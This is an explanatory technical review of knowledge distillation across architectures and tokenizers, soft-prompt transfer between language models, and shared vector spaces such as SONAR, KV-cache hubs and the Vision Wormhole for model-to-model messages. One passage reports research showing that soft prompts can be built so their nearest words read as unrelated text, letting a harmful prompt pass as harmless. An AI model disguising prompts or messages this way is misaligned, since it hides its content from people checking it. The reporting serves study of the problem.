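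In *Perspective-Aware Teaching*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a Swin-T teacher to train object detectors based on ResNet-18, which have to locate objects as well as classify them. The student scored 33.3 out of 100 on the standard measure when trained alone, 33.4 with One-for-All, 34.1 with output distillation and 35.2 with FitNets. FitNets did worst on some classification pairs but better than the other two methods here, because class predictions contain no information about where objects are.

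### Four later methods

Lin and colleagues still compare hidden states, but make the comparison more flexible. Their method cuts the student's features from all four stages into patches and mixes them with an attention layer, so that a convolutional student can combine distant parts of the image before the comparison. Small trainable blocks also adjust the teacher's features based on how much they differed from the student's at the previous step. For some teacher-student pairs, the blocks made the teacher's features identical to the student's, which left the student nothing to learn. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the teacher's predictions.

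With ConvNeXt-T as the teacher and DeiT-T as the student, FitNets reached 60.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding the attention layer raised accuracy to 70.1%, still below the 73.0% for output distillation. Letting the teacher's features adapt as well raised it to 79.6%, so most of the gain over output distillation came from moving those features towards the student's. The full method also beat FitNets on object detection, scoring 35.6, but took about three times as long to train as output distillation.

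*UHKD* (Yu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removes information about position with a Fourier transform, which describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude and a phase, and shifting the list changes only the phases, provided that numbers pushed off one end re-enter at the other. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have a squared distance of 2, but their magnitudes are both (1, 1, 1, 1). UHKD discards the phases, filters and averages the teacher's magnitudes, and trains the student to match them through a learned projector. Over the twelve CIFAR-100 pairs, its students averaged 82.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for output distillation and 66.3% for FitNets. On twelve ImageNet pairs, the averages were 74.6%, 73.5% and 72.8%, respectively.

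Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Complementary Distillation*, build the training target from both the teacher and the student. They join the teacher's last hidden state to an intermediate one from the student, and a small network turns the combination into four sets of class predictions. They add the teacher's logits to each set and train the student's output to match all four. Another loss keeps the four sets different from one another. In their experiments with different teacher and student architectures, all the students were convolutional networks. On ImageNet, their students beat those trained with output distillation by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

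*HACD* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses only the networks' class predictions, not their hidden states. It subtracts the average from each network's predictions and scales the result to length 1. It then trains the student so that its vector for an image is closer to the teacher's vector for that image than to the teacher's vectors for the other images in the batch. The student learns how the teacher arranges images relative to one another without having to copy exact probabilities. On CIFAR-100, students trained with two older methods that match such relations between hidden states performed slightly worse on average than students trained without a teacher.

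These are the published accuracies for three of the CIFAR-100 pairs:

| Method | Swin-T → ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T → DeiT-T | ConvNeXt-T → ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 74.0% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Output distillation | 78.7% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| FitNets | 78.9% | 60.8% | 45.5% |
| One-for-All | 80.5% | 75.8% | 81.2% |
| Perspective-aware teaching | 81.2% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| UHKD | 83.1% | 77.0% | 83.6% |
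| Complementary distillation | 82.8% | – | – |
| HACD | 85.0% | 82.5% | 81.8% |

The table makes the newer methods look better than they are. Its figures for output distillation and FitNets come from Hao and colleagues (2023), and later papers repeat them alongside results from students trained with different settings. When Wang and Zhou reran output distillation with their own settings, its score rose from 78.7% to 79.7% for the first pair and from 73.0% to 81.2% for the second. The training settings therefore account for 8.2 of the 9.5 points by which HACD beats the published figure for the second pair. The rerun baseline also beats the published results of One-for-All, perspective-aware teaching and UHKD on that pair, though they too might improve with the same settings. HACD's advantage is more convincing for the first pair, where it beats the rerun baseline by 5.3 points.

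### What the networks have in common

Most methods that avoid FitNets' failures discard some architecture-specific information. UHKD discards position, while One-for-All and HACD discard everything except class predictions. *Aligning in a Compact Space* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) averages features over regions of the image before comparing them, which removes fine detail. With ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-T on ImageNet, it reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for FitNets. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the full hidden states of different architectures are compatible.

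It also does not show that the networks converged on class predictions as a common space, since they share that space only because people trained both on the same list of labels. Two models without a common list would need some other space to be compared in. Even with the same labels, predictions from different designs are not fully comparable. Wang and Zhou found that the transformer and MLP teachers gave much more concentrated predictions than the convolutional one. Among the five wrong classes each teacher ranked highest, about 30% of the convolutional teacher's belonged to the same broad category as the correct class, compared with 14 to 16% for the other teachers.

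In *You Don't Need Aligned Representations*, Etcibasi and Cinbis (2026) show that the common space can be arbitrary. They draw 500 random vectors, keep them fixed, and describe each image by its cosine similarity to each one. This resembles a relative representation, except that the anchors are random directions instead of encoded inputs. A fixed random map converts the teacher's features into this space, and the student learns its own map. The method beat One-for-All by up to 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet.

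The student still has to reproduce much of the teacher's geometry, because a random projection into enough dimensions approximately preserves the similarities between inputs. It just doesn't have to use the teacher's coordinates. By default, Etcibasi and Cinbis compare only features from the last stage, and including earlier stages made the students worse. This suggests that networks with different architectures are easier to match near the output, where their features are closer to the labels they share.

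All these accuracies measure how well the student classifies images, but they don't test whether it could use the teacher's hidden states as input. A network that has learned from another's outputs may be no better at using the other's hidden states.

### Language models with different tokenizers

Output distillation between language models normally compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token at each position. If their tokenizers differ, neither the positions nor the lists of possible tokens match. For example, if the teacher has one token for "unhelpful" and the student splits it into "un", "help" and "ful", the teacher makes one prediction and the student makes three.

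The usual way to align positions is to find the places where both tokenizers have a boundary. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for text that the student writes during training. Between two shared boundaries, each model has a group of tokens that spells the same text, and multiplying the probabilities within a group gives that model's probability for the text. If the student gives its three tokens for "unhelpful" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, its probability for the word is 0.09, while the teacher's might be 0.12. Approximate Likelihood Matching, as *CSD* (2026) describes it, compares these probabilities for each piece of text that occurs and combines the probabilities of all alternatives into one remainder. The student would then learn to move from (0.09, 0.91) towards (0.12, 0.88).

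This ignores the probabilities the teacher assigns to alternatives, which provide much of the value of output distillation. *CSD* therefore compares a set of possible continuations that both models can spell, with a remainder for everything else. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) use a table that links each student token to a few teacher tokens. The table starts from spelling rules and can be refined during training. They argue that comparing only tokens with identical spellings discards useful matches and suppresses tokens that a task may need. For example, if the teacher writes numbers digit by digit, training could suppress a student's single token for "201". In all four combinations of teacher and student, their method had the highest average accuracy among the cross-tokenizer methods they tested.

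Multiplying token probabilities is also only an approximation, because it leaves out the other ways the student could split "unhelpful" into tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) derives a way to compute the exact probability that a model gives to a text under another tokenizer's vocabulary, for byte-pair tokenizers, a common type. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, instead compare the models through bytes, the units in which computers store text. With models of one to eight billion parameters, this simple method was competitive with much more complicated ones. But no method improved results consistently across all tasks, and Singh and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved.

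These methods let one developer's model learn from another's without requiring their hidden states to match. They convert both models' predictions into probabilities over pieces of text, so they cannot be used to send vectors in place of text. They also require the teacher's probabilities, which a company may not want to give a competitor.

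## Moving soft prompts from one language model to another

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors given to a language model in place of written instructions. Moving one to a second model is close to sending that model a message in vectors. This could let a company train a prompt cheaply on a small model and use it on a large one, or keep its trained prompts when it replaces the model they were made for.

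### How a soft prompt is trained

A soft prompt takes the place of the token embeddings of written instructions. Training begins with m vectors, v₁ to v_m, of the same length as those embeddings. It places them next to the input x and adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log P(y | v₁, …, v_m, x)

where the sum runs over training examples and y is the correct output. The model's weights stay frozen, but each step has to trace the error back through the whole model to its input. For BERT-base, a prompt of five vectors has only 3,840 trainable numbers.

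Soft prompts are a hard test of translation because their vectors can end up far from the embedding of any token. No text produces these vectors, so researchers cannot collect paired data by running both models on the same input. They could train a prompt for the same task on the second model, but it would not be the only correct translation, because many different prompts do a task about equally well. This leaves the function test, which checks whether the second model does the task when given the translated prompt.

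### Reusing a prompt without translation

Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, copied prompts unchanged between models whose vectors have the same length. They tested the prompts on LAMA, which requires a model to supply the right word for 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, copied prompts scored about 0.1%, compared with 46 to 51% for prompts trained on the receiving model. The highest score for copied prompts between any pair of models was 6.3%.

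Copying a soft prompt to another model can also lower that model's accuracy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, trained prompts on a two-layer model distilled from Llama-2-7B, then copied them to Llama-2-7B. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the large model scored 78.7% without a soft prompt and 55.3% with the copied one. Its accuracy also fell on the three other classification tasks in the main comparison.

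*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a partial exception within one model family. Prompts of one to three vectors, trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, helped it find objects in unfamiliar kinds of image, such as aerial photographs. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they raised its average score from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100, while the older model scored 14.7 with the same prompts. The newer model's score rose on 13 of 20 image collections and fell on 7, by an average of about three points either way. The average gain is weak evidence of transfer because these are single runs, and results in this setting vary by 20 to 28% between random seeds.

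### A trained projector

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, studied 17 language tasks of six types. On a single model, a prompt trained for one task often worked for another of the same type, such as a task using a different kind of review, but it generally failed on tasks of other types.

To move prompts between models, they trained a projector, a two-layer network that converts a whole prompt for RoBERTa-large into one for T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They first trained it to minimise the distance to the prompt that T5 had learned for the same task. This worked for the training task but did no better than random prompts on the others. They then trained the projector on T5's own errors at the task, which gave these accuracies:

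| Task | Random prompt | Prompt trained on T5 | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 19.8% | 76.6% | 80.3% | 19.8% |
| Restaurant reviews | 17.0% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49.0% | 97.4% | 89.3% | 48.8% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 31.8% | 90.5% | 32.4% | 89.8% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 31.9% | 93.4% | 33.6% | 88.2% |

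(MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another.)

Su and colleagues conclude that projected prompts transfer to tasks of the same type as the projector's training task. But a projector that produced the same sentiment prompt for T5 whatever its input would show much the same pattern, because sentiment prompts already work across sentiment tasks. The table is therefore weak evidence that the projector translated anything from RoBERTa.

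Projected prompts were also useful as starting points for further training on T5, but this too may have little to do with their content. On SST-2, training reached the usual accuracy 19 times faster with prompts from the laptop projector and 18 times faster with prompts from the MNLI projector, even though the MNLI projector's prompts had scored at chance on that task.

To find out what predicts whether a prompt will work on another task, Su and colleagues recorded which neurons each prompt activated in the model's top three layers. On a single model, two prompts that activated similar sets of neurons were more likely to work on each other's tasks. The rank correlation between this similarity and transfer performance was 0.50 for RoBERTa-large and 0.37 for T5-XXL, only slightly higher than the 0.45 and 0.34 for the best measure based on the prompts' vectors.

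### Matching similarities to shared words

Wu and colleagues' method uses relative representations, without a projector or any training on the task in the receiving model. The anchors are tokens that both models have in their vocabularies. The first step computes the similarity of a source prompt vector v to each anchor, keeps the 8,192 highest similarities and sets the rest to zero, which gives a list r_A(v).

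The second step searches the target model's space for a matching vector v′, much as Hüttebräucker and colleagues' receiver does, by adjusting a random vector to maximise

cos(r_A(v), r_B(v′))

where r_B(v′) is the relative representation of v′ in the target model. In the three-word example, with dog and car as anchors, a prompt vector (0.6, 0.8) in model A has similarities 0.6 and 0.8. The vector with those similarities in model B is (−0.8, 0.6), which is also what the rotation between the models gives.

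Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so the last step shifts and rescales the new vectors to match the mean and spread of the target's token embeddings. The search uses only the target's embedding table, so the target model does not have to run until the prompt is finished.

The accuracies on LAMA, with prompts of five vectors, were:

| Target model | Written prompt | Prompt trained on target | From BERT-base | From RoBERTa-base | From both |
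|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 50.6% | – | 31.3% | – |
| RoBERTa-base | 20.5% | 46.2% | 17.7% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 32.2% | 52.0% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 32.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6% | 41.1% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| ALBERT-base | 18.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| ALBERT-large | 24.4% | 43.8% | 16.8% | 24.7% | 26.5% |

Prompts from RoBERTa-base surpass written ones on four of five targets, but prompts from BERT-base do so on only one, although Wu and colleagues say that prompts from both models surpass written ones. Still, the prompts carried task information between BERT and RoBERTa, which share no weights.

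To combine two sources, the method searches for a vector whose similarities best match those of both source prompts. The combined prompts beat written ones on all four targets in the last column and reached about 60% of the accuracy of prompts trained on the target. Combining helped most when the sources were poor. On RoBERTa-base, prompts from BERT-base and BERT-large scored 17.7% and 7.6% separately but 27.6% together. Wu and colleagues suggest that a prompt trained on one model encodes that model's quirks along with the task, and that adding a second source reduces their effect.

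Larger models were worse sources. Prompts from RoBERTa-large never scored above 12.5% on another model. Transfer between RoBERTa and GPT-2, which have different designs, worked in only one direction. Prompts from RoBERTa-base scored about 14% on three sizes of GPT-2, above the 5 to 10% for written prompts, but a prompt from the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.4% on RoBERTa-base.

Wang and colleagues later tried the method on Llama-2-7B, with their two-layer model as the source. The method scored 62.4% on SST-2, compared with 78.7% without a soft prompt, and also lowered accuracy on the other three tasks. The source was very small, so the result does not show that the method fails for every pair of newer models.

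### Prompts that read as unrelated text

It would be simpler to replace each soft vector with the nearest token and send the resulting text. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this text can have nothing to do with the task. They trained soft prompts on GPT-2 to minimise

task loss + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L

where p is the soft prompt, e holds the embeddings of an arbitrary text of L tokens, and γ = 0.01 sets how strongly the prompt must stay close to that text. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences.

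On four tasks, the nearest tokens reproduced 94 to 98% of the chosen text on average, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with unconstrained prompts. Both figures were slightly worse on the fifth task. With one prompt, the model sorted news by topic with 89% accuracy, even though the prompt's nearest tokens exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, it rated film reviews, though the nearest tokens read as a line of computer code. Prompts constrained to match a correct description of their task did no better than those constrained to match irrelevant text.

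Khashabi and colleagues explain that many vectors share the same nearest token, and that a deep network can respond very differently to each of them. Requiring a soft prompt to stay close to unrelated words lowered accuracy by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest, so a prompt's nearest words can be chosen more freely in larger models. They warn that a seller could pass off a harmful prompt as harmless by showing buyers only its nearest words.

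These prompts were built to mislead, and ordinary ones may be easier to read. In *Your Model Already Knows*, replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token kept most of the improvement. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the same replacement cut the accuracy of BERT-base's prompts from about 50% to 13%, even without moving them to another model.

A translated prompt can land near the right words and still fail, because a prompt for a different task may lie in the same region. A map that works for words can also fail for prompts. Wu and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the embeddings of shared tokens and used it to translate prompts. When they fitted it from BERT-base to itself, where a perfect map would change nothing, the translated prompts reached only 26.8% accuracy.

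Better methods for turning soft prompts into text might avoid the problem, since any language model can read text. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) trains a translator that turns soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into written ones. According to the paper, every other base model would probably need its own translator.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* has the model describe the objects in each image while the soft prompt is active, then condenses the descriptions into written instructions. The instructions scored 12.5 on the original model, but the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the text contained little of what the prompt had learned. On Qwen3.5-9B, the raw vectors beat the written instructions on 18 of 20 image collections.

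### Sending a prompt through a shared space

In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) moved soft prompts between two small Gemma-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They translated each prompt's key-value cache (the vectors that a transformer stores at each layer and uses when processing later tokens) through a space that both models share.

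Dery and colleagues test transfer by trying to recover a hidden prompt. A language model receives an instruction, such as a request for a disaster film in the form of a cake recipe, and writes several hundred responses. The researchers then train a soft prompt, without using the instruction, to make the source model give those responses a high probability. If the transfer works, the translated prompt should make the target model do the same. The researchers created about 6,000 such tasks and kept 200 for testing.

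They had first trained the translation on ordinary text, where it worked well, but this did almost nothing for soft prompts. The table shows the target model's loss on the responses, where lower is better:

| | Seed 1 to seed 2 | Seed 2 to seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random soft prompt on the target | 4.932 | 4.932 |
| Translated, untrained adapters | 4.847 | 4.897 |
| Translated, adapters trained on text | 4.832 | 4.890 |

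The adapters are the networks that convert caches into and out of the shared space. Training them on text lowered the loss by at most 0.015, while the loss varied between tasks with a standard deviation of almost 0.5.

Dery and colleagues then trained the adapters further on up to 5,800 of the prompt tasks to reduce the target model's loss. Translated prompts for the 200 unseen tasks then did much better than random ones and approached prompts trained directly on the target. Adapters first trained on text did best, so that training helped once it was followed by training on soft prompts. Unlike Su and colleagues' projector, these adapters could not succeed by always producing the same prompt, since each test task had its own hidden instruction. However, the two models had the same design, tokenizer and training data, which makes translating between them easier.

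### Training on the receiving model

The best results on larger models also come from training with the receiver. Wang and colleagues' method, POST, is for a customer who does not want to show private data to the company that runs a large model. The company distils a small model from the large one and sends it to the customer, who trains a soft prompt on it and returns only the prompt. The company then uses public text to train a prompt for the large model, so that the large model's predictions match those of the small model with the customer's prompt. A second loss trains the new prompt to change the large model's predictions in the same way that the customer's prompt changes the small model's, which helps when the small model is weak.

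With Llama-2-7B as the large model, the accuracies were:

| Task | Large model, no soft prompt | Small model, own prompt | Large model, POST | Large model, prompt trained on private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Tweets | 44.5% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% |
| AriseTV | 76.6% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| MPQA | 53.1% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 92.4% |

The POST column shows the result for each task with the better of two public datasets. With the other dataset, accuracy on MPQA was 76.2%, below the small model's own score.

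POST worked less well when the small model had learned from the same text without imitating the large one. On tweets, for example, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 45.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of a common feature space. It could also have happened because the two models' predictions were less similar, since POST compares only their outputs. In another test, giving the small model the same output layer as the large one helped slightly, while giving it the same token embeddings had no consistent effect.

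*PromptEmbedder* (2026) has one language model generate soft prompts for another, and trains a linear map between their embedding spaces, which may differ. *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by moving prompts across model families. Each user's prompt is a single vector that helps a model predict how they will rate a film or a business. A small network, trained on the target model's prediction errors, converts every user's vector.

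Prompts converted between two sizes of Llama had a typical error of 0.914 stars on Amazon film ratings, compared with 0.941 for prompts retrained from scratch. Training the converter on 2,000 of the 30,287 users gave an error of 0.932 and took about half an hour instead of 24 hours. Prompts still worked after four conversions in a row, from Llama to Qwen, Gemma, StableLM and Phi-3, with a final error of 0.928. Combining a user's prompts from Llama and StableLM gave a lower error on Phi-3 than either did alone.

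These results show that vectors from one developer's model can be made useful in another's, but some of the success probably comes from what the converter learns about the task. On a news dataset, the source model with its own prompts scored 0.531 at ranking articles by how likely each user was to click them, where 0.5 is chance. With the converted prompts, the target model scored 0.655. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one converter trained on many users generalises better than prompts trained separately. If so, part of what the target model receives comes from the converter's training data rather than from the source model's vectors.

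## One shared space for many models

Each of Zhao and colleagues' converters moves prompts from one particular model to another. If N models are all to exchange vectors this way, each needs a converter to each of the other N − 1, or N(N − 1) in total. A hub space needs only two maps per model, one into the space and one out of it, or 2N in total. Ten models would need 90 converters or 20 maps, and an eleventh would add 20 converters or 2 maps. The hub needs fewer maps only when there are four or more models. With three models, both designs need six, and with two, the hub needs twice as many.

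The saving matters because direct translators can be large. *The Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one learned link between two small Qwen models that takes up 818 MB, compared with 988 MB for the receiving model itself.

Text already serves as a hub between language models, since they can all read and write it. A shared vector space is worth building only if it is faster than text or carries information that text leaves out.

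### What a hub costs

A message sent through a hub is translated twice, and each translation adds error. Suppose each translation produces a vector whose cosine with the correct one is 0.9. If the two errors point in unrelated directions, the final cosine is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When both maps are linear, multiplying their matrices in advance eliminates the extra time for the second translation but doesn't reduce the error.

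The simplest option is to use one model's embedding space as the shared space. That model then needs no maps of its own, which leaves 2(N − 1) maps, or 18 for ten models. But any distinction missing from that space is lost when translating between the other models. In the three-word example, if the hub were a third model with the same vector for dog and cat, a translation from A to B could no longer distinguish the two words. The alternative is to train a new space together with the maps, as vec2vec does. Such a space suits the models used in training, but may suit models added later less well.

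A developer who replaces one of ten models has to fit two new maps with a hub, but 18 new translators with direct translation. If the reference model changes, however, the developer has to refit every map.

### Sentence vectors shared by many languages

The oldest hubs of this kind connect languages. Researchers in machine translation have long wanted an interlingua, a representation of meaning independent of any particular language, so that each language needs only to be translated into and out of it.

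Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, came close to this with a system called LASER. One recurrent network encodes each sentence, in any of 93 languages, as a single vector. During training, a decoder had to translate the sentence using only that vector. This is easier when sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors, whatever language they are in. A classifier trained only on English vectors then worked on the other languages without changes.

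Once such a space exists, new encoders can join it without changing the old ones. Duquenne, Gong and Schwenk (2021), in *Multimodal and Multilingual Embeddings for Large-Scale Speech Mining*, trained a speech encoder to place recordings close to LASER's vectors for the matching text. They used it to compare audiobooks in four languages with billions of sentences from the web, and found more than 20,000 hours of speech with translations. This is feature distillation without a projector, so the speech encoder has to adopt LASER's coordinates.

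In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) extended the idea to 200 languages and added a decoder that turns vectors back into text. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) describes how SONAR works. The encoder and decoder start from the weights of a translation model. The encoder computes one vector per token, and SONAR averages these into a single vector for the sentence. Training combines translating sentences, restoring corrupted ones, and bringing the vectors of translations closer together. SONAR translates by encoding a sentence in one language and decoding its vector into another.

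The decoded sentence usually keeps the meaning but not the exact wording. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), "at this restaurant" comes back as "in this restaurant". In the same paper, the point halfway between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" decodes to "I like to walk in the park". The point halfway between a review describing terrible food and slow service and one praising both decodes to a sentence saying that the food is excellent and the service slow. An inaccurate translation into such a space could therefore produce a fluent sentence that is wrong, with no sign of the error.

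The newest version, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 4,200 language varieties. The researchers first built a space for 200 languages, starting from a pretrained language model. To preserve small differences in meaning, they included "hard negatives", sentences that resemble the correct translation but mean something else. They then trained student encoders to reproduce the vectors of this space, first for the remaining languages and then for speech in 177 languages. When matching Bible verses to their translations across 1,560 languages, the new encoder made one fifteenth as many errors as earlier models. It also translated from these languages into English much better than language models with billions of parameters.

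These encoders share a space because people trained them to, so their success provides little evidence about whether models converge by themselves. It does show that a network can learn another's coordinates even if it has a different design and processes speech instead of text.

### Models that compute in the shared space

Large Concept Models, which Meta introduced in 2024, operate in SONAR's space. They take a text as a sequence of sentence vectors and predict the next vector, which the SONAR decoder turns into a sentence.

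Predicting vectors is awkward because a text can continue in many ways. Suppose that the next sentence has the vector e₁ or e₂, with equal probability. The prediction v that minimises the expected squared error

½‖v − e₁‖² + ½‖v − e₂‖²

is the midpoint, (e₁ + e₂)/2. If the two candidates were the sentences about running in the park and walking in the library, the model would announce a walk in the park. Large Concept Models can avoid this with diffusion, which turns random noise into one plausible vector over many steps. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, found a simpler solution. They pass the predicted vector through the frozen decoder and train the model on how much probability the decoder gives to each token of the real next sentence. With up to 1.3 billion parameters, their models wrote text of competitive quality, but they are still very small.

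Janeiro and colleagues trained a language model called Spectrum to read sentence vectors, using only English text. It could then answer questions in thousands of languages and about speech, because the encoders already mapped those languages and speech into the same space. On a multilingual reading test, it scored 61%, 16% better than the by then old Llama 3.2 3B.

Two models could exchange sentence vectors without translation if their developers both built them on SONAR, Meta's encoder. Ordinary models such as Qwen and Gemma do not compute in this space, so they would have to write out each sentence before encoding it, which would remove most of the benefit of avoiding text.

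### A common space for attention caches

Dery and colleagues, who also sent soft prompts through a hub, built their hub around the key-value cache. Ordinary language models already compute this cache, and it contains far more detail than one vector per sentence. Each model gets two adapters. One combines all the layers of the model's cache into one long vector per token in the shared space, and the other converts such vectors into a cache with the number of layers the model needs. Nobody has to decide which layers of two models correspond. Each adapter is itself a transformer, about a quarter of the size of the model it serves.

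During training, model A reads the first s tokens of a text. The adapters translate its cache for model B, which never sees those tokens and has to predict the rest. The loss is

−Σ log P_B(x_t | C, x_{s+1}, …, x_{t−1})

where C is the translated cache and the sum runs over the tokens after the first s. Only the adapters change. Dery and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for differences between the translated cache and B's own. This made predictions worse, much as direct matching can miss what matters to the receiver in model stitching.

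They tested four groups of models, from closely related to unrelated:

| Models | Shared trained weights | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of one 200M run | Yes | Amount of training |
| Russian and Spanish versions of one 200M model | Yes | Language of further training |
| Three 100M models | No | Random seed |
| A 100M and a 400M model | No | Seed, number of layers (4 and 16), amount of training |

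Translation worked in all four groups. In the second group, the Spanish model processed the beginning of a text and the Russian model continued it in Russian. Among the three seeds, translation in every direction gave results close to or better than those with the receiving model's own cache. The 100M model predicted text better with the 400M model's cache than with its own.

Part of the translated cache's advantage over the receiver's own cache comes from the adapters, since a model's own cache also improved when it was mapped into the shared space and back. Between two 200M models, the four adapters had 238 to 645 million parameters in total, and larger adapters did better.

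A comparison on two 200M models with different seeds shows how much the adapters had to do. The figures are prediction losses, where lower is better:

| Cache given to the receiver | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| The other model's, untranslated | 4.94 | 3.97 |
| Translated by linear maps | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| Translated by the largest adapters | 3.06 | 3.08 |

Linear maps were enough to match the receiver's own cache. This is consistent with McCann's finding that small transformers with the same design and data differ largely by a rotation. The maps were large, though, because they also expanded the cache to at least eight times its normal width.

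The most important test of the hub added a fourth seed to the three 100M models. Dery and colleagues froze the existing adapters and trained only the new model's two adapters, using translations to and from seeds 2 and 3. Caches could then be translated between the new model and seed 1 in both directions, with only slightly worse results than on the trained routes. If the space had only linked separate pairs of models, this untrained route should have failed.

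Dery and colleagues trained all these models with a Gemma-2 design, the same vocabulary, and at most 400 million parameters (not counting token embeddings). The loss could in principle handle different vocabularies, since the sender and receiver process different parts of the text, but they did not test this. Their experiments show that a hub can join models with different seeds and sizes, but not that it can join models from different developers.

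### The Vision Wormhole

Liu and colleagues' method, the Vision Wormhole, joins models from different developers: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Google's Gemma 3, Hugging Face's SmolVLM2 and Liquid AI's LFM2.5-VL. All are vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of vectors and insert them among the token embeddings. The method puts its messages where the image vectors would normally go.

Each model gets a codec, made up of an encoder and a decoder with about 50 million parameters in all. A message travels in four steps:

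1. The sender reads its prompt but writes no text. It repeatedly feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, which produces a long series of hidden states.
2. The sender's encoder compresses the series into 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers each.
3. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant) carries these into the reference model's version of the space, and another carries them into the receiver's version.
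4. The receiver's decoder turns the result into a change Δ and a strength g between 0 and 1. The receiver then gets X + gΔ in place of an image, where X is what it would compute for a fixed dummy image.

Each codec trains on its own model alone. The model first reads a short text in the normal way, then receives the same text through the codec. Training minimises

‖h_codec − h_text‖² + 0.25 · KL(P_text ‖ P_codec)

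plus a term that keeps the change to a normal size. Here h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, P is the prediction of the next token, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with 0 for a perfect match. Separately trained codecs have different coordinates, so Liu and colleagues fit the affine maps by ridge regression on 300 anchor texts. One map serves all 1,026 positions. It cannot move content from one position to another, so it works only if, for example, the 17th vector plays a similar role in both codecs.

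Liu and colleagues chose the image input because text-only models are trained only on token embeddings, and arbitrary vectors can make them produce nonsense. But soft prompts show that text-only models can use other vectors if those vectors are trained for them. The image input may make training easier, but it is probably not essential.

The message has a fixed length, so the two models' tokenizers do not have to match. It contains 525,312 numbers even when there is little information to send, and *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that some messages may use only a small fraction of this capacity.

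### Comparing the Vision Wormhole with text

In the main experiments, a planner, a critic and a refiner worked on each problem in turn and passed on their work, and a fourth model gave the answer. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. Averaged over six teams, accuracy was 6.0 points higher with the Vision Wormhole than with text messages, and the teams finished 1.69 times faster.

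The average hides a lot of variation. Out of 54 combinations of team and benchmark, accuracy fell in 11 and the Vision Wormhole was slower in 7, mostly on programming. The largest speedup, more than fivefold, came on competition mathematics, where each written output could run to 20,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy for each team, along with the score of the answering model working alone:

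| Planner and refiner | Critic and answerer | Answerer alone | Text | Vision Wormhole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | 50.8% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| LFM 1.6B | Qwen 2B | 50.8% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | Qwen 2B | 50.8% | 45.2% | 52.1% |
| LFM 1.6B | Gemma 4B | 55.7% | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | Gemma 4B | 55.7% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| All four models | Qwen 2B answers | 50.8% | 43.4% | 51.8% |

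The Vision Wormhole beat text in five of the six teams, but its gain in the first team is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues compare the teams with single models, they list a higher text score for that team, 55.8%, which would turn the gain into a loss.

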